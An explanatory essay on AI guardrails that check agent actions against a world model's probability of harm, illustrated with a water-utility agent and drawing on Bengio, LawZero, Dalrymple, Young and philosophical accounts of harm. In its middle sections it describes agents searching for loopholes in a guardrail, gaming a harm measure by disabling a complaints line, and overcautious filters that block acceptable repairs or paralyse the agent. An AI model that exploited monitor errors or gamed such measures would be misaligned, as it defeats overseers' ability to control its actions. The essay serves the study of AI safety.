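# Does an AI Guardrail Need a Correct Definition of Harm?

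## How a guardrail built on a world model works

In AI safety, a guardrail is a filter that checks each action an AI system proposes and blocks those it rates as too risky. Guardrails for chatbots, such as LlamaGuard, look for harmful text in what people type and what the chatbot writes back. Many AI systems now also run commands, edit files and control equipment. *DreamGuard* (2026), a paper on one recent filter, points out that a guardrail for such systems has to check the safety of actions. Whether an action is safe depends on its consequences, so several groups of researchers have proposed guardrails that use a predictive model of the world to check each action before allowing it.

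A guardrail is appealing because recognising harm looks easier than giving a powerful system good goals, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. Critics reply that a guardrail needs the right utility function (a score for every possible outcome), so it is as hard to specify as good goals. Whether they are right depends on which part of the guardrail they mean, because some parts need much more information about human values than others.

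### Agents, world models, queries and harm events

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe agents as systems that observe their environment and act in it to achieve goals. They say agency comes in degrees and grows with a system's intelligence, how strongly goals direct its behaviour, and its affordances (the range of things it can do).

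Suppose an agent runs a city's water system. It reads pressure sensors, opens and closes valves, and books repair crews. It proposes to close a pumping station overnight for repair. The chance that households lose water is 2% if the repair goes ahead and 5% if it doesn't, because a main may burst without the repair.

Those two figures come from a world model, which predicts how the world responds to the agent's actions. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) require the model to predict what would happen as a result of a given output, in enough detail to express the safety requirement. It need not model the whole world. Engineers write some world models by hand, as they do for aircraft controllers, and train others on data. For the pumping station, a hydraulic simulation might be enough if the only question is how much water is lost. But it would contain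 nothing about patients, so it could not estimate the chance that a dialysis clinic has to turn people away.

A guardrail needs a world model that can be queried for the probability of an event, given a context and a proposed action. In Bengio and colleagues' design, a query is a pair (X, Y), where X holds the question and its context and Y is a candidate answer. The model returns the probability of Y given X. For the repair, X would contain tonight's state of the network and the statement that the station closes until morning, and Y would be "some household loses water". Replacing the closure in X with "the station keeps running" gives the probability of Y without the closure.

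X is easy to misread as a question about correlation. The guardrail needs the probability of an outage if the agent *makes* a station close, so its model has to represent causes. Operators tend to close stations that are already failing, so closures and outages go together in a utility's records. A model that learned only this correlation would make every closure look dangerous.

The guardrail checks the probability of the harm event, H, which either occurs or does not. Designers can state H formally or in ordinary language, and they can make it as narrow as a dry tap or as broad as "people come to serious harm". H is one kind of specification, a statement of what a system must or must not bring about.

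### One decision, step by step

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, give the threshold rule in its simplest form. The guardrail rejects an action *a* in a situation *s* if

P(H = 1 | s, a) > C

where C is a limit that people have fixed in advance. (The model has already taken in past observations, so the formula leaves them out.) With C at 3%, the guardrail passes the repair. With C at 1%, it blocks it.

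The same paper shows one way to compute the left-hand side. The model runs through the situations *s′* that might follow the action, and multiplies the probability of each by the probability that it counts as harmful:

P(H = 1 | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × P_harm(H = 1 | s′)

Suppose the model predicts a 98% chance of normal water supply in the morning and a 2% chance of dry taps. If H means "some household loses water", the harm factor is 1 for dry taps and 0 for normal supply, so the sum is 2%. If H means "a resident comes to serious harm", and dry taps lead to that one time in ten, the harm factor for dry taps is 0.1 and the sum is 0.2%. Both calculations use the same forecast and differ only in the harm factor, which depends on a view about what matters to people.

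C also depends on a view about what matters. No fact about water mains determines whether a 2% risk of an outage is tolerable. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally leave such risk criteria to collective deliberation.

When the guardrail blocks an action, the system either does nothing or falls back on a safe default. In the water system, this can make the harm the guardrail is meant to prevent more likely. With C at 1%, the guardrail blocks the repair, so the station keeps running unrepaired and the risk to households is 5% instead of 2%. A rule that evaluates only the proposed action cannot account for the risk of blocking it.

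Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, use a rule that compares the two branches. It works with log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Their guardrail takes the log-odds of H if the system releases an output, subtracts the log-odds of H if the system withholds it, and blocks the output when the excess reaches a threshold α. They define the rule for releasing a prediction, but the arithmetic carries over to the repair:

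- with the repair: ln(0.02/0.98) ≈ −3.89
- without it: ln(0.05/0.95) ≈ −2.94

The repair lowers the log-odds of an outage by about 0.95. The rule counts any decrease as zero excess, so the repair passes at every positive α.

Bengio and colleagues caution that their framework assumes withholding is the conservative option. They say that where abstention is itself risky, the threshold needs separate analysis and the agent needs a conservative default action. For the water company, that might be calling the engineer on duty, or making the repair with water tankers standing by. Somebody has to choose the default, and doing so requires some knowledge of what people can tolerate.

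Both rules also apply to one action at a time, and small risks accumulate. In the 2024 paper's example, 25 actions with a 10% chance of harm each give a 93% chance of harm overall. Fifty independent nights at 2% would give about 64%. The 2026 paper therefore sets a separate limit on the added risk from the whole run of decisions, and it acknowledges that keeping each step under α does not by itself keep the total under that limit.

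An exact filter would pass all acceptable actions and block all others. A conservative filter is meant to pass only acceptable actions, and to do so it blocks many acceptable ones too. A water company with a conservative filter will sometimes postpone repairs that it should have made. How much that matters depends on what happens when the filter blocks an action.

### The proposals, 2024 to 2026

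Dalrymple and colleagues set out the "guaranteed safe AI" framework in 2024. It has three components: a world model, a safety specification that describes mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier proves that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does.

The Bayesian guardrail paper followed in August 2024, and Bengio and colleagues published it at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. It focuses on the verifier. The method starts from a posterior, which is the set of probabilities assigned to competing hypotheses after seeing the data. It then derives upper limits on the probability of harm that hold with high probability, even though nobody knows which hypothesis is true.

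"Scientist AI", proposed in February 2025, is a system trained to explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. It combines a world model that generates theories with an inference machine that answers queries. As a guardrail, it would gather the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimate the probability that an action violates at least one of them, and reject the action if that probability is too high.

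Yoshua Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build this system, according to the Canadian technology news site BetaKit. Its formal safety case, from July 2026, concerns the predictor inside the guardrail and includes a theorem that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. In September, LawZero (2026) announced that it now expects Scientist AI to provide guardrails for today's frontier models and that Canada and Germany have committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to the work.

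Other groups have built simpler versions. *SafePred* (2026) describes a guardrail for agents that operate computers, with a language model serving as the world model. *DreamGuard* replaces the language model with a small recurrent network, which needs less computation and keeps a running estimate of risk. Neither has the guarantees that the theoretical proposals seek. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) also reports that the predictions can be unreliable, and that even reliable ones may not change what the agent does. Under the threshold rule above, however, the agent doesn't decide how to use the prediction, because the filter uses it to block actions directly.

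### Three problems under one name

"Harm is hard to specify" can mean at least three things, and people on both sides of the dispute slide between them.

One difficulty is deciding what counts as harm. The water company must decide whether H covers an hour of low pressure or a night of brown water, and how many households must lose water before it counts. These are questions about values, so improving the simulator will not settle them. Bengio and colleagues call choosing the right harmful event a very difficult normative question and leave it to the designers.

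A model may also estimate the probability of something other than the harm people meant. Suppose that everyone in the city agrees to define H as "some household loses water", but the model has learned from the utility's records, which contain only reported outages. It may then return the probability of a *reported* outage, which is lower, and which an agent could reduce further by taking the complaints line out of service. Whether the taps actually ran dry is a latent variable, meaning that the data never show it directly and the model must infer it. This is an instance of a general problem called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to get a model to report what it represents as true rather than what a person would believe. Improving the definition of H does little here, because the definition was already fine.

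Finally, it can mean that an answer that is reliable on ordinary proposals becomes unreliable once an agent searches for exceptions. If the guardrail wrongly passes one in a thousand of the plans it should block, an agent that submits a single bad plan has a 0.1% chance of getting it through. An agent that submits a thousand different bad plans has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through, if the errors are independent. An agent that has learned where the errors lie needs far fewer attempts. Optimisation pressure is a search of this kind, by an agent or by training, that favours actions the guardrail wrongly passes. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* lists as an open problem how to make sure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

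The three problems call for different remedies. Public deliberation might produce a good definition of harm without making the model's answers less misleading. An honest model might give a correct probability for an event that nobody should have cared about. A filter might do well on both problems in testing but still fail against an agent with enough attempts. Someone who shows that one of these problems is as hard as alignment has shown little about the other two, unless they also show how the problems are connected.

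### What full alignment would require

Full alignment means making an agent's own goals match what people want across everything it can do. Dalrymple and colleagues rank safety specifications from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which encodes everything that humans might want in all contexts. "No household loses water" is at about level 3 because it is a limited property that engineers can write down by hand. Full alignment requires the content of a level 7 specification, whether someone writes it down or the agent learns it.

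Aligning an agent with human values requires a correct description of those values, and the agent must also adopt them as its goal. The Scientist AI proposal describes two ways this can fail. In goal misspecification, the stated goal can be interpreted in ways nobody intended, like a law with loopholes. In goal misgeneralisation, the stated goal is right, but the agent learns a different one in training that happens to produce the same behaviour until the system is deployed. A perfect description of human values would prevent only goal misspecification.

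A fully aligned water agent would have to weigh the repair against its cost, the crew's night shift, the pressure at the hospital, next year's budget and whatever else the city's residents care about. It would also have to choose well among all the available plans, including ones no engineer had thought of. The guardrail receives one plan and passes or blocks it. To do this, it needs a harm event, a threshold and a tolerable default, but it doesn't have to rank acceptable plans.

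The two tasks also differ in how strongly they encourage an agent to exploit errors in the specification. An agent that maximises a score can usually gain by raising it further, so it has an incentive to exploit any error in the score. To remove this incentive, Dalrymple and colleagues want safety specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that once a plan is safe enough, making it look safer brings no further reward. This removes only the incentive to exceed the safety requirement. The agent still has goals of its own, and if those are bad, it gains every time a harmful plan gets past the filter.

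## The argument that a guardrail needs the right utility function

The case against guardrails starts from how much a general-purpose agent can do. Its steps are these:

1. A general-purpose agent can affect anything that people value.
2. A filter that leaves out some kind of harm passes the actions that cause it.
3. The filter therefore has to cover every kind of harm.
4. Most useful actions risk some harm and do some good, so the filter also has to weigh harms against benefits, and against each other, as people would.
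5. Anything that weighs all outcomes as people would contains the right utility function, which is the very thing that nobody knows how to write down for an aligned agent.

If all five hold, a designer who can specify the filter could have given the agent good goals in the first place.

The claim about how much an agent can affect is most plausible for systems that talk to people. A chatbot can change what its users believe and want, and some of those changes are welcome, while a controller that only opens valves has few ways to hurt anyone. When Dalrymple and colleagues announced their framework on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, a commenter asked what specification would let a system change someone's ideas radically without driving them insane. The commenter expected an adequate safety specification to be about as hard to find as one for full alignment.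 A defender of the framework largely agreed about very capable general-purpose chatbots, but proposed that people use such systems only through narrow deployments, each with its own agreed specification, and said this could still bring world-changing economic growth.

The claim about missed harms closely resembles work on objectives. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, models an incomplete objective as a reward that depends on only some of the attributes that describe the world. Suppose the water company rewards its agent for pressure, purity and low cost, but forgets about noise. The agent will run pumps under bedroom windows all night if that saves a little money, and a filter that doesn't check for noise will pass the plan. Leaving noise out of the filter does less damage than leaving it out of the reward, because the filter gives the agent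 no reason to make noise. But an agent whose own goals leave noise out will still propose noisy plans whenever they are slightly cheaper.

*Safe AI and moral AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against this conclusion. It defines a safe AI as one whose behaviour doesn't unduly harm or endanger humans, and perhaps other sentient beings, and claims that safety in this sense is conceptually independent of moral alignment. That seems right for extreme cases, since a machine that does nothing is safe and has no morals. But the definition depends on the word "unduly", and deciding which harms are undue is the weighing that the fourth step requires.

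So the argument depends on whether a filter has to weigh harms as well as cover them. A crude filter can cover many harms without weighing them. For example, the water company could block every plan that involves the hospital's supply without deciding how bad an hour of low pressure on a ward would be. It would have to decide that only if it wanted to allow some of those plans.

### Letting the model choose the action

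A shorter version of the objection leaves out the filter. If the world model could correctly calculate the expected utility of any action, someone could use it to compare the available actions and carry out the best one. Nobody would need an untrusted agent, or a guardrail to contain it. If the model cannot calculate expected utility correctly, the critic continues, the guardrail has nothing reliable to check.

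Yoshua Bengio accepts the first half of this argument. In a 2026 interview, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours recalled the criticism that an oracle (a system that only answers questions) would be too easy to turn into an agent. He asked whether LawZero planned to do something like that while keeping the original model's safety properties. "Yes, exactly," Bengio replied. LawZero plans to ask the predictor how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and to use the answers to build a policy (a rule for choosing actions).

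He gives practical reasons for starting with a guardrail. Companies already have untrusted agents and can add a predictor to their existing monitors without rebuilding anything. He also expects a guardrail to need less computing power because it specialises in predicting harm. The agent version would need training on roughly the scale of the leading models, which LawZero cannot pay for by itself.

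The second half of the objection is weaker. Bengio's question is about the probability of events that somebody has named, and it doesn't mention utility. For the pumping station, the question might be how likely the crew is to finish by Friday without any household losing water. A model can estimate that well without assessing whether the repair was worth the money. It can therefore make accurate forecasts without a correct utility function, and a guardrail can use them once people have said which events to forecast.

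Picking the action with the highest reported probability creates a separate danger, because the search tends to select actions whose probability the model has overestimated. Bengio considers this kind of over-optimisation the main thing to prevent, so he wants to train the agent and the guardrail together.

### Recovering utilities from pass-or-block answers

A critic can still reply that the filter's verdicts implicitly encode the utility function. This is true of an exact filter, as a short calculation shows.

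Suppose that an action is acceptable when its expected utility is at least that of abstention. Set the utility of abstention to 0 and the utility of one good outcome, a finished repair with the water still on, to 1. To find the utility *u* of some bad outcome, describe to the filter a series of imaginary actions. Each leads to the good outcome with probability *p* and to the bad one with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected utility is

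p + (1 − p)u

The filter passes the action when this is 0 or more. As *p* rises, the verdict flips from "block" to "pass" at the point where

p + (1 − p)u = 0, which gives u = −p / (1 − p)

Suppose the bad outcome is a night without water and the filter's verdict flips at *p* = 0.9. Then *u* = −0.9/0.1 = −9, so the filter treats that outcome as nine times as bad as the repair is good. If the bad outcome is instead a week of contaminated water and the verdict flips at *p* = 0.999, then *u* = −999.

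Each question can halve the range that contains the flip, so ten questions are enough to estimate *p* to within about 0.001. Near *p* = 0.9, that gives *u* to within about 0.1.

Once one bad outcome has a utility, the same method can assign utilities to good outcomes. For example, a gamble could lead to either the dry taps, with a utility of −9, or a new main for a whole district. If the verdict changes when the probability of the new main is 0.75, the new main has a utility of 3, because 0.75 × 3 = 0.25 × 9. Health economists measure patients' preferences in much the same way, using a question called the standard gamble.

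Repeating this for every outcome recovers the whole utility scale. The scale even shows how two acceptable plans compare, although the filter only passes or blocks one plan at a time. Anyone with such a filter would therefore have the ranking that an aligned agent needs.

The calculation assumes that the filter makes no mistakes in either direction and that "acceptable" means "at least as good in expectation as abstaining". It also assumes that the filter is right about every mixture of outcomes, including ones that no real plan would produce. If the filter only has to be right about pumping stations, its verdicts can be used to infer utilities only for outcomes that pumping stations can cause. The equivalence with alignment therefore holds for an exact filter around a general-purpose agent, and it weakens as the filter becomes less exact or the agent more specialized.

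### Why cruder filters reveal less

Suppose a 1% limit on the probability of a single harm event, H, replaces the exact filter. If a harmless outcome with probability *p* is mixed with a harmful one, and both are described fully enough to settle whether H has occurred, the probability of H is 1 − *p*. The verdict therefore changes at *p* = 0.99 whether the taps are dry for a night or a month, and the formula assigns −99 to both.

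Someone who queries this filter can learn the limit and which outcomes count as harm, but not which harmful outcome is worse or which harmless one people would prefer, because the filter doesn't contain that information. Dalrymple and colleagues make the general point in their announcement that a safety specification can be a utility function, but can also be something much simpler, such as a ban on communicating outside certain channels.

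Sorting outcomes into harmful and harmless saves the designers some work, but not an enormous amount. Sorting a thousand outcomes this way takes a thousand yes-or-no judgements. Ranking them takes at least about 8,500, and placing them on a utility scale takes more. Some of the thousand judgements may still be as contentious as any in ethics, and a broad H such as "people come to serious harm" leaves many cases open to dispute.

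A conservative filter needs fewer firm judgements. Suppose it passes an action only when it can establish that the expected utility is at least 0. If it passes the mixture at *p* = 0.99, then *u* is at least −99. If it blocks the mixture, we can't infer anything about *u*, because the outcome may be terrible or the filter may have been unable to establish that the action is acceptable. Similarly, a water company that blocks every plan with a real chance of brown water doesn't have to decide whether brown water is a nuisance or a disaster.

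The five-step argument therefore fails at the step from covering harms to weighing them. A conservative filter still has to cover the harms that matter, because it will pass plans that cause any harm it leaves out. But it can cover a harm by overestimating it, whereas an aligned agent that did the same would choose badly.

### Does an incomplete definition doom the filter?

Young (2025) argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that every specification of a concept like harm is incomplete, no matter how much data or how sophisticated an algorithm is used to produce it.

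The argument uses information theory. Let O be the truth about whether something is harmful, and let S be the AI system's specification of harm. Entropy, written Ent(O) here to keep it apart from the harm event H, measures in bits how uncertain O is. Mutual information, MI(O; S), measures how many of those bits the specification supplies. Young's theorem is that for any external concept with some ambiguity or dependence on context, so that Ent(O) > 0,

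MI(O; S) < Ent(O)

Young derives this from the externality of O and the data processing inequality, a standard result that processing data cannot add information about its source. If engineers build S from examples and rules, S can contain no more information about harm than those examples and rules do.

But the data processing inequality alone shows only that MI(O; S) is *at most* Ent(O). The two can be equal, as when a written record of a fair coin toss captures the toss's full one bit of entropy. To get a strict inequality, Young has to assume that the data about harm don't fully capture the truth about harm. Young calls this assumption "externality" and supports it with philosophical arguments that concepts like harm and fairness don't reduce to a set of rules. The theorem gives this view a precise form, but someone who rejects the view can reject the theorem's premise.

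Bengio would probably not reject it. He told 80,000 Hours that a mathematical formula for harm is essentially impossible in domains that involve people and society. He also said he doesn't need one, because the predictor works with statements in ordinary language and can represent uncertainty about what they mean.

Even if Young is right that every specification of harm is incomplete, a conservative filter can still avoid passing harmful plans, as long as the missing information concerns plans that it blocks anyway. Suppose the water agent is equally likely to propose any of 100 plans, of which 10 are plainly harmful, 70 are plainly fine, and 20 are borderline. Half of the borderline plans are harmful, but the filter cannot identify which ones. The table compares three filters on these plans. The last column gives the share of Ent(O) that each filter's verdicts capture.

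| Filter | Harmful plans passed | Acceptable plans blocked | Share of information captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the plainly harmful and all the borderline plans | 0 of 20 | 10 of 80 | 62% |
| Nearly exact, with one mistake | 1 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 89% |
| Blocks everything | 0 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 0% |

Young calls this share the Safety-Capability Ratio and proposes it as a measure of how well a system is aligned. Of the three filters, the one that scores best is the only one that lets a harmful plan through. The ratio counts a missed harm and a needless block as the same sort of error, but a conservative filter is meant to treat them differently.

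The example assumes that the 70 good plans are clearly good. If every plan is harmful on some reasonable reading, a conservative filter will block them all, and Young's incompleteness will leave the system unable to act. Whether this happens depends on whether the ambiguity affects only some plans or all of them. Most valve settings are uncontroversial, but advice to someone who is thinking of leaving a marriage may have no clearly safe version.

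Young also proves that even a simplified version of checking whether a system has interpreted its own instructions consistently is NP-complete, which means no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case. Young concludes that any fast system must rely on heuristics and will leave some cases unverified. This is a serious obstacle for a filter that has to pass every acceptable plan, but a conservative filter can block the plans it fails to verify in time.

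*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions to the incomplete contracts that economists have long studied. A complete contract would produce the desired behaviour in every state of the world, but nobody can write one, partly because some states can't be observed and others can't be proved to whoever enforces the contract. People manage with incomplete contracts because they can draw on a supporting structure outside the text. The paper proposes research on AI that can replicate the thinking people use to connect a contract to this structure. An agent acting alone would need that ability to fill a gap in its instructions, and the critics of guardrails doubt that anyone knows how to supply it. A guardrail can handle a gap more simply, by stopping the plan and passing it to a person.

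Young's own remedy is to limit what a machine can physically do by bounding its speed, force and reach, whatever its software computes. The model is a circuit breaker, which trips on current regardless of any argument for keeping the power on. For the water company, the equivalent would be a valve that can only close slowly, since a sudden closure can burst a pipe. The valve contains no definition of harm, and it prevents some harmless fast closures along with the dangerous ones. It is itself an incomplete, conservative filter, so Young's argument against perfect specifications is compatible with using crude ones.

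### When blocking is costly

The defence of conservative filters has assumed that blocking loses little, and the calculation above set the value of blocking to 0. When that assumption is wrong, the decision to block once again depends on expected utility.

The pumping station is such a case. If an outage counts as −1 and nothing else counts, the repair, with its 2% chance of an outage, is worth −0.02, and abstention, with its 5% chance, is worth −0.05. The absolute limit of 1% blocks the repair and so makes the expected result worse by 0.03.

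The log-odds rule that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2026 avoids this mistake because it compares the repair with abstention, and so allows the repair. It needs no utility function here because it compares two probabilities of the same event, and a 2% chance of an outage is better than a 5% chance however bad the outage is.

That advantage disappears when an action lowers the risk of one harm and raises the risk of another. Suppose that closing the station also lets the pressure drop, which can draw dirty water into the pipes, so that the chance of contamination rises from 0.1% to 0.4%. The answer now depends on how the designers set up H:

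- If H is an outage, the repair lowers the risk and passes.
- If H is contamination, the log-odds rise from −6.91 to −5.52. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail blocks the repair.
- If H is "an outage or contamination", and the two never happen together, the total risk falls from 5.1% to 2.4% and the repair passes.

A water engineer would ask how much worse contamination is than an outage. None of these settings accounts for that ratio, which is part of a utility function. For every 100 nights like this one, the repair prevents three outages and causes 0.3 contaminations, so it is worth doing only if contamination is less than ten times as bad as an outage.

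This ratio is only a piece of a utility function, however. The company needs one ratio for this decision, and nine would be enough to compare ten kinds of harm if the harms simply add up. It doesn't need to know how residents would rank every possible future for their city. But if people also count lost benefits as a harm of blocking, the number of comparisons grows quickly. Blocking a medical research plan might delay a treatment, and weighing that delay against the plan's risks takes the kind of judgement that the critics said a filter would need.

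The log-odds rule also departs from expected utility by counting a given increase in risk more heavily when the harm was very unlikely to begin with. Raising the chance of a harm from 0.001% to 0.01% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, while raising it from 10% to 20% adds only 0.8. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail blocks the first action and allows the second, though the second adds over a thousand times as much probability of the same harm.

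Bengio and colleagues also assume that withholding is the conservative option when they set a limit for the whole system, which they measure against a policy of always abstaining. A predictor that always abstains is merely silent, but if the water agent always abstained, repairs might stop. If years of neglect made a serious outage 90% likely, an agent that kept the chance at 80% would add no risk by this measure, even though a competent engineer would be appalled by an 80% chance. An agent whose inaction can cause harm needs a better baseline than abstention.

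The commenter on the Alignment Forum also worried that a system acting cautiously under many possible safety specifications might do nothing, or might hold the world on some least harmful path that nobody would choose. The respondent conceded that doing nothing is the most likely way for the approach to fail, and suggested tasks that designers could probably specify without causing paralysis. For example, robots could install solar panels without hurting animals or irreversibly changing existing structures, speaking to people only from a script. The respondent admitted that such tasks may not be enough to end the period of acute risk from AI.

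*A list of core AI safety problems*, which sets out the plan behind the Safeguarded AI programme, makes the same trade-off explicitly. It proposes to specify the absence of a catastrophe and a few bounded tasks, such as supplying clean water, and to leave human values in general for later. This is meant to allow more time to solve the full alignment problem, which the plan describes as harder than reducing the risk of extinction. The trade-off is reasonable as long as people can tolerate everything the filter blocks in the meantime. It becomes less reasonable if they come to depend on the agent for urgent decisions, because each needless block then itself causes harm.

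### LawZero's concession

Bengio and colleagues at LawZero partly agree with the critics. They write in the 2026 paper that choosing a harm event that can withstand optimisation pressure would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". This is close to the conclusion of the five-step argument, but it adds the condition that the definition must hold up under a search for its gaps.

They add that H need not be perfect for their purposes, because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis of the system. If developers rewarded a system for making H less likely, training would favour any behaviour that avoided H as defined, including behaviour that exploited gaps in the definition. They propose to train their predictor only to give accurate probabilities for whatever event people ask about, with no reward for what happens after it answers, so a flaw in H doesn't affect what it learns.

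One of their examples is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where H is severe harm to some number of users who were healthy at the start. To cause H, a predictor would have to misjudge many replies as safe over long conversations with many people. The designers might define "severe" slightly wrongly, but a campaign of manipulation on that scale would probably still meet their definition.

This reply has two important limits. The paper's theorem applies to whichever harm event the designers choose, so if they choose badly, the guarantee covers the wrong event. The theorem also covers only harms that take many coordinated errors, not harm from a single honest mistake, such as one poor forecast about a water main.

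Most importantly, the reply concerns a predictor without goals. Bengio and colleagues say their argument does not cover adversarial queries or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. They explain why their training process would not search for the gaps in H, but an untrusted agent with its own goals still might.

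## What a definition of harm has to settle

Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of the harm event to the designers, but there is no standard definition of harm for them to use. Philosophers have proposed several accounts, all of which face counterexamples, and since 2022 computer scientists have turned some of them into formulas. The accounts differ on cases that a guardrail could easily encounter.

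### Worse off than otherwise

The best-known account of harm, the counterfactual comparative account, compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. As Hanna (2015) puts it in *Harm*, an event harms someone overall if and only if it makes things go worse for them, on the whole, than they otherwise would have gone. To work out what would have happened, philosophers consider the possible worlds where the event doesn't happen and pick the one most like the actual world. If the water agent closes the pumping station and a household loses water that it would otherwise have kept, the closure harmed the household.

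This suits a guardrail, because a world model already predicts what would happen with and without an action. But the account gives odd results when something else would have caused the same damage, a situation known as preemption. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) analyses an example of Ben Bradley's in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the heart attack left him no worse off and, on this account, did not harm him.

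A filter that compares acting with abstaining has the same problem. If a water main is about to burst and cut off a street's water supply, the filter will let the agent cut it off a minute earlier. That may be tolerable, since blocking the agent would not have kept the water on. The problem is worse with two agents. If each is ready to cut off the water, and each agent's guardrail predicts that the other agent will do it anyway, both guardrails will allow it, even though blocking both agents would have kept the water on.

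The account also has trouble separating harm from a failure to benefit. In another of Bradley's examples, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades him to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman's change of mind harms him, which Bradley finds implausible. Hanna accepts the result. The Joker surely harms Robin a little by stopping the gift, and he stops it only by changing Batman's mind, so that change of mind has the same effect on Robin. Anyone who thinks the loss is too small to call harm can add a minimum size to the definition. Hanna suspects that people resist the conclusion because they "moralize" harm, meaning they are more willing to call an act harmful when they think it is wrong.

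If withheld benefits count as harm, the water company's agent harms residents whenever it turns down an optional improvement, and the filter harms them whenever it blocks one.

A third difficulty, the non-identity problem, concerns people who would not otherwise exist. Suppose the company drains an aquifer to supply a new town. A century later the town has bad water, but its founding changed who met whom, so none of the current residents would have been born without it. If their lives are worth living, the plan has made none of them worse off than they would otherwise have been.

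One response is to drop the comparison and treat certain states, such as pain, disease and death, as harms whatever the alternative was. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, object that a thief who takes half of someone's lottery jackpot harms the winner, even though having half a jackpot is not a bad state to be in. Gardner (2014) also rejects the non-comparative account, but argues that its failure doesn't rule out every solution based on harm. Bradley (2012), in *Asymmetries in Benefiting, Harming and Creating*, argues that bringing someone into existence can harm or benefit them. Unruh, in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, counts both a loss of well-being over time and the presence of ill-being as harms, so a resident who has been ill since birth suffers a harm even without a better past. A guardrail can ignore this debate when it checks tonight's valve settings, but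 not when it checks fifty-year plans.

### Should designers drop the word?

Bradley thinks cases like these discredit the concept of harm. In a passage quoted by Beckers and colleagues, he calls it "a Frankensteinian jumble" and says better-behaved notions should replace it. Guardrail designers can follow this advice more easily than moral philosophers can. They could define H as "a resident dies" or "a household has no water for six hours" without mentioning harm.

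Others defend the concept. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* starts from the idea that a harmful event has a negative influence on someone's well-being, and treats the main rival accounts as attempts to capture that idea. Hanna argues that critics expect too much of a definition. It can identify harms without settling how much each one matters morally, which may also depend on theories of well-being, rights and what people deserve. Beckers and colleagues add that preemption also defeats the simplest definition of causation, which says that the effect would not have happened without the cause. They say that more careful formal definitions handle preemption well.

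Laws use the word "harm", which is also a practical reason to keep working on the concept. Beckers and colleagues count more than 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act. Replacing "harm" with a list of events removes only some of the difficulty. A company that forbids its agent to cause a six-hour outage still has to define "cause" for cases where a water main was about to burst anyway.

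### Counterfactual harm

Richens and colleagues turn the comparative account into a formula. They start with a causal model, a set of variables and equations that show how each variable depends on others. Some variables are background facts, such as whether a patient is allergic to a drug. Once these are fixed, the equations determine what happens under every possible action. The model can therefore show what would have happened to the same patient under a different treatment, which no clinical trial can do.

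The next step is to choose a default action, written ā, as the baseline. This might be no treatment, a placebo or standard care. If someone takes action *a* in context *x* and the outcome is *y*, the harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

The sum runs over the outcomes *y\** that might have followed the default action, and U measures how good an outcome is for the person affected. Each term is the amount by which the person would have been better off under *y\**, multiplied by the probability of *y\** given what actually happened. If they would have been worse off, the term is zero. Averaging the sum over the possible outcomes *y* gives the expected harm before anyone acts. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped, and expected benefit minus expected harm equals the gain in expected utility over the default.

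Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%, so 80% survive here too. Richens and colleagues assume that the fatal reaction to treatment 2 is unrelated to whether a patient would have recovered without treatment. On that assumption, 100 patients fare as follows:

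| What happens | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lives, and would have lived untreated | 50 | 40 |
| Lives, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Dies, and would have died untreated | 20 | 10 |
| Dies, but would have lived untreated | 0 | 10 |

If survival has a utility of 1 and death 0, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. The expected benefits are 0.3 and 0.4. Both treatments therefore have the same expected utility, 0.3 higher than no treatment.

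The guardrail rules described earlier also can't tell the two treatments apart if H is "the patient dies", because both treatments reduce the probability of H from 50% to 20%. To tell them apart, the guardrail would need a different event, "the patient dies and would have lived untreated", and a model that can estimate its probability.

Survival rates alone don't determine that estimate. If we know only that 50% of patients survive untreated and 80% survive with a treatment, the share of patients it kills who would otherwise have lived could be anywhere from 0 to 20%. Richens and colleagues suggest using an upper limit on harm when the causal model is unknown, as a conservative filter would. But the upper limit here is 20% for both treatments, so the filter would rate the harmless one as just as risky as the other.

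Whether the difference should matter is also debatable. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1 because it never kills a patient who would have lived. But a patient who doesn't know which row of the table they belong to has an 80% chance of survival with either treatment, and might reasonably be indifferent. Whether a death from treatment is worse than a death from disease is a value judgement, and the formula only makes it possible to act on that judgement.

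### What the theorem on expected utility proves

Richens and colleagues also prove that maximising expected utility can be harmful in their sense. They call an action strictly harmful if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. An objective is strictly harmful if at least one policy that maximises it sometimes chooses such an action.

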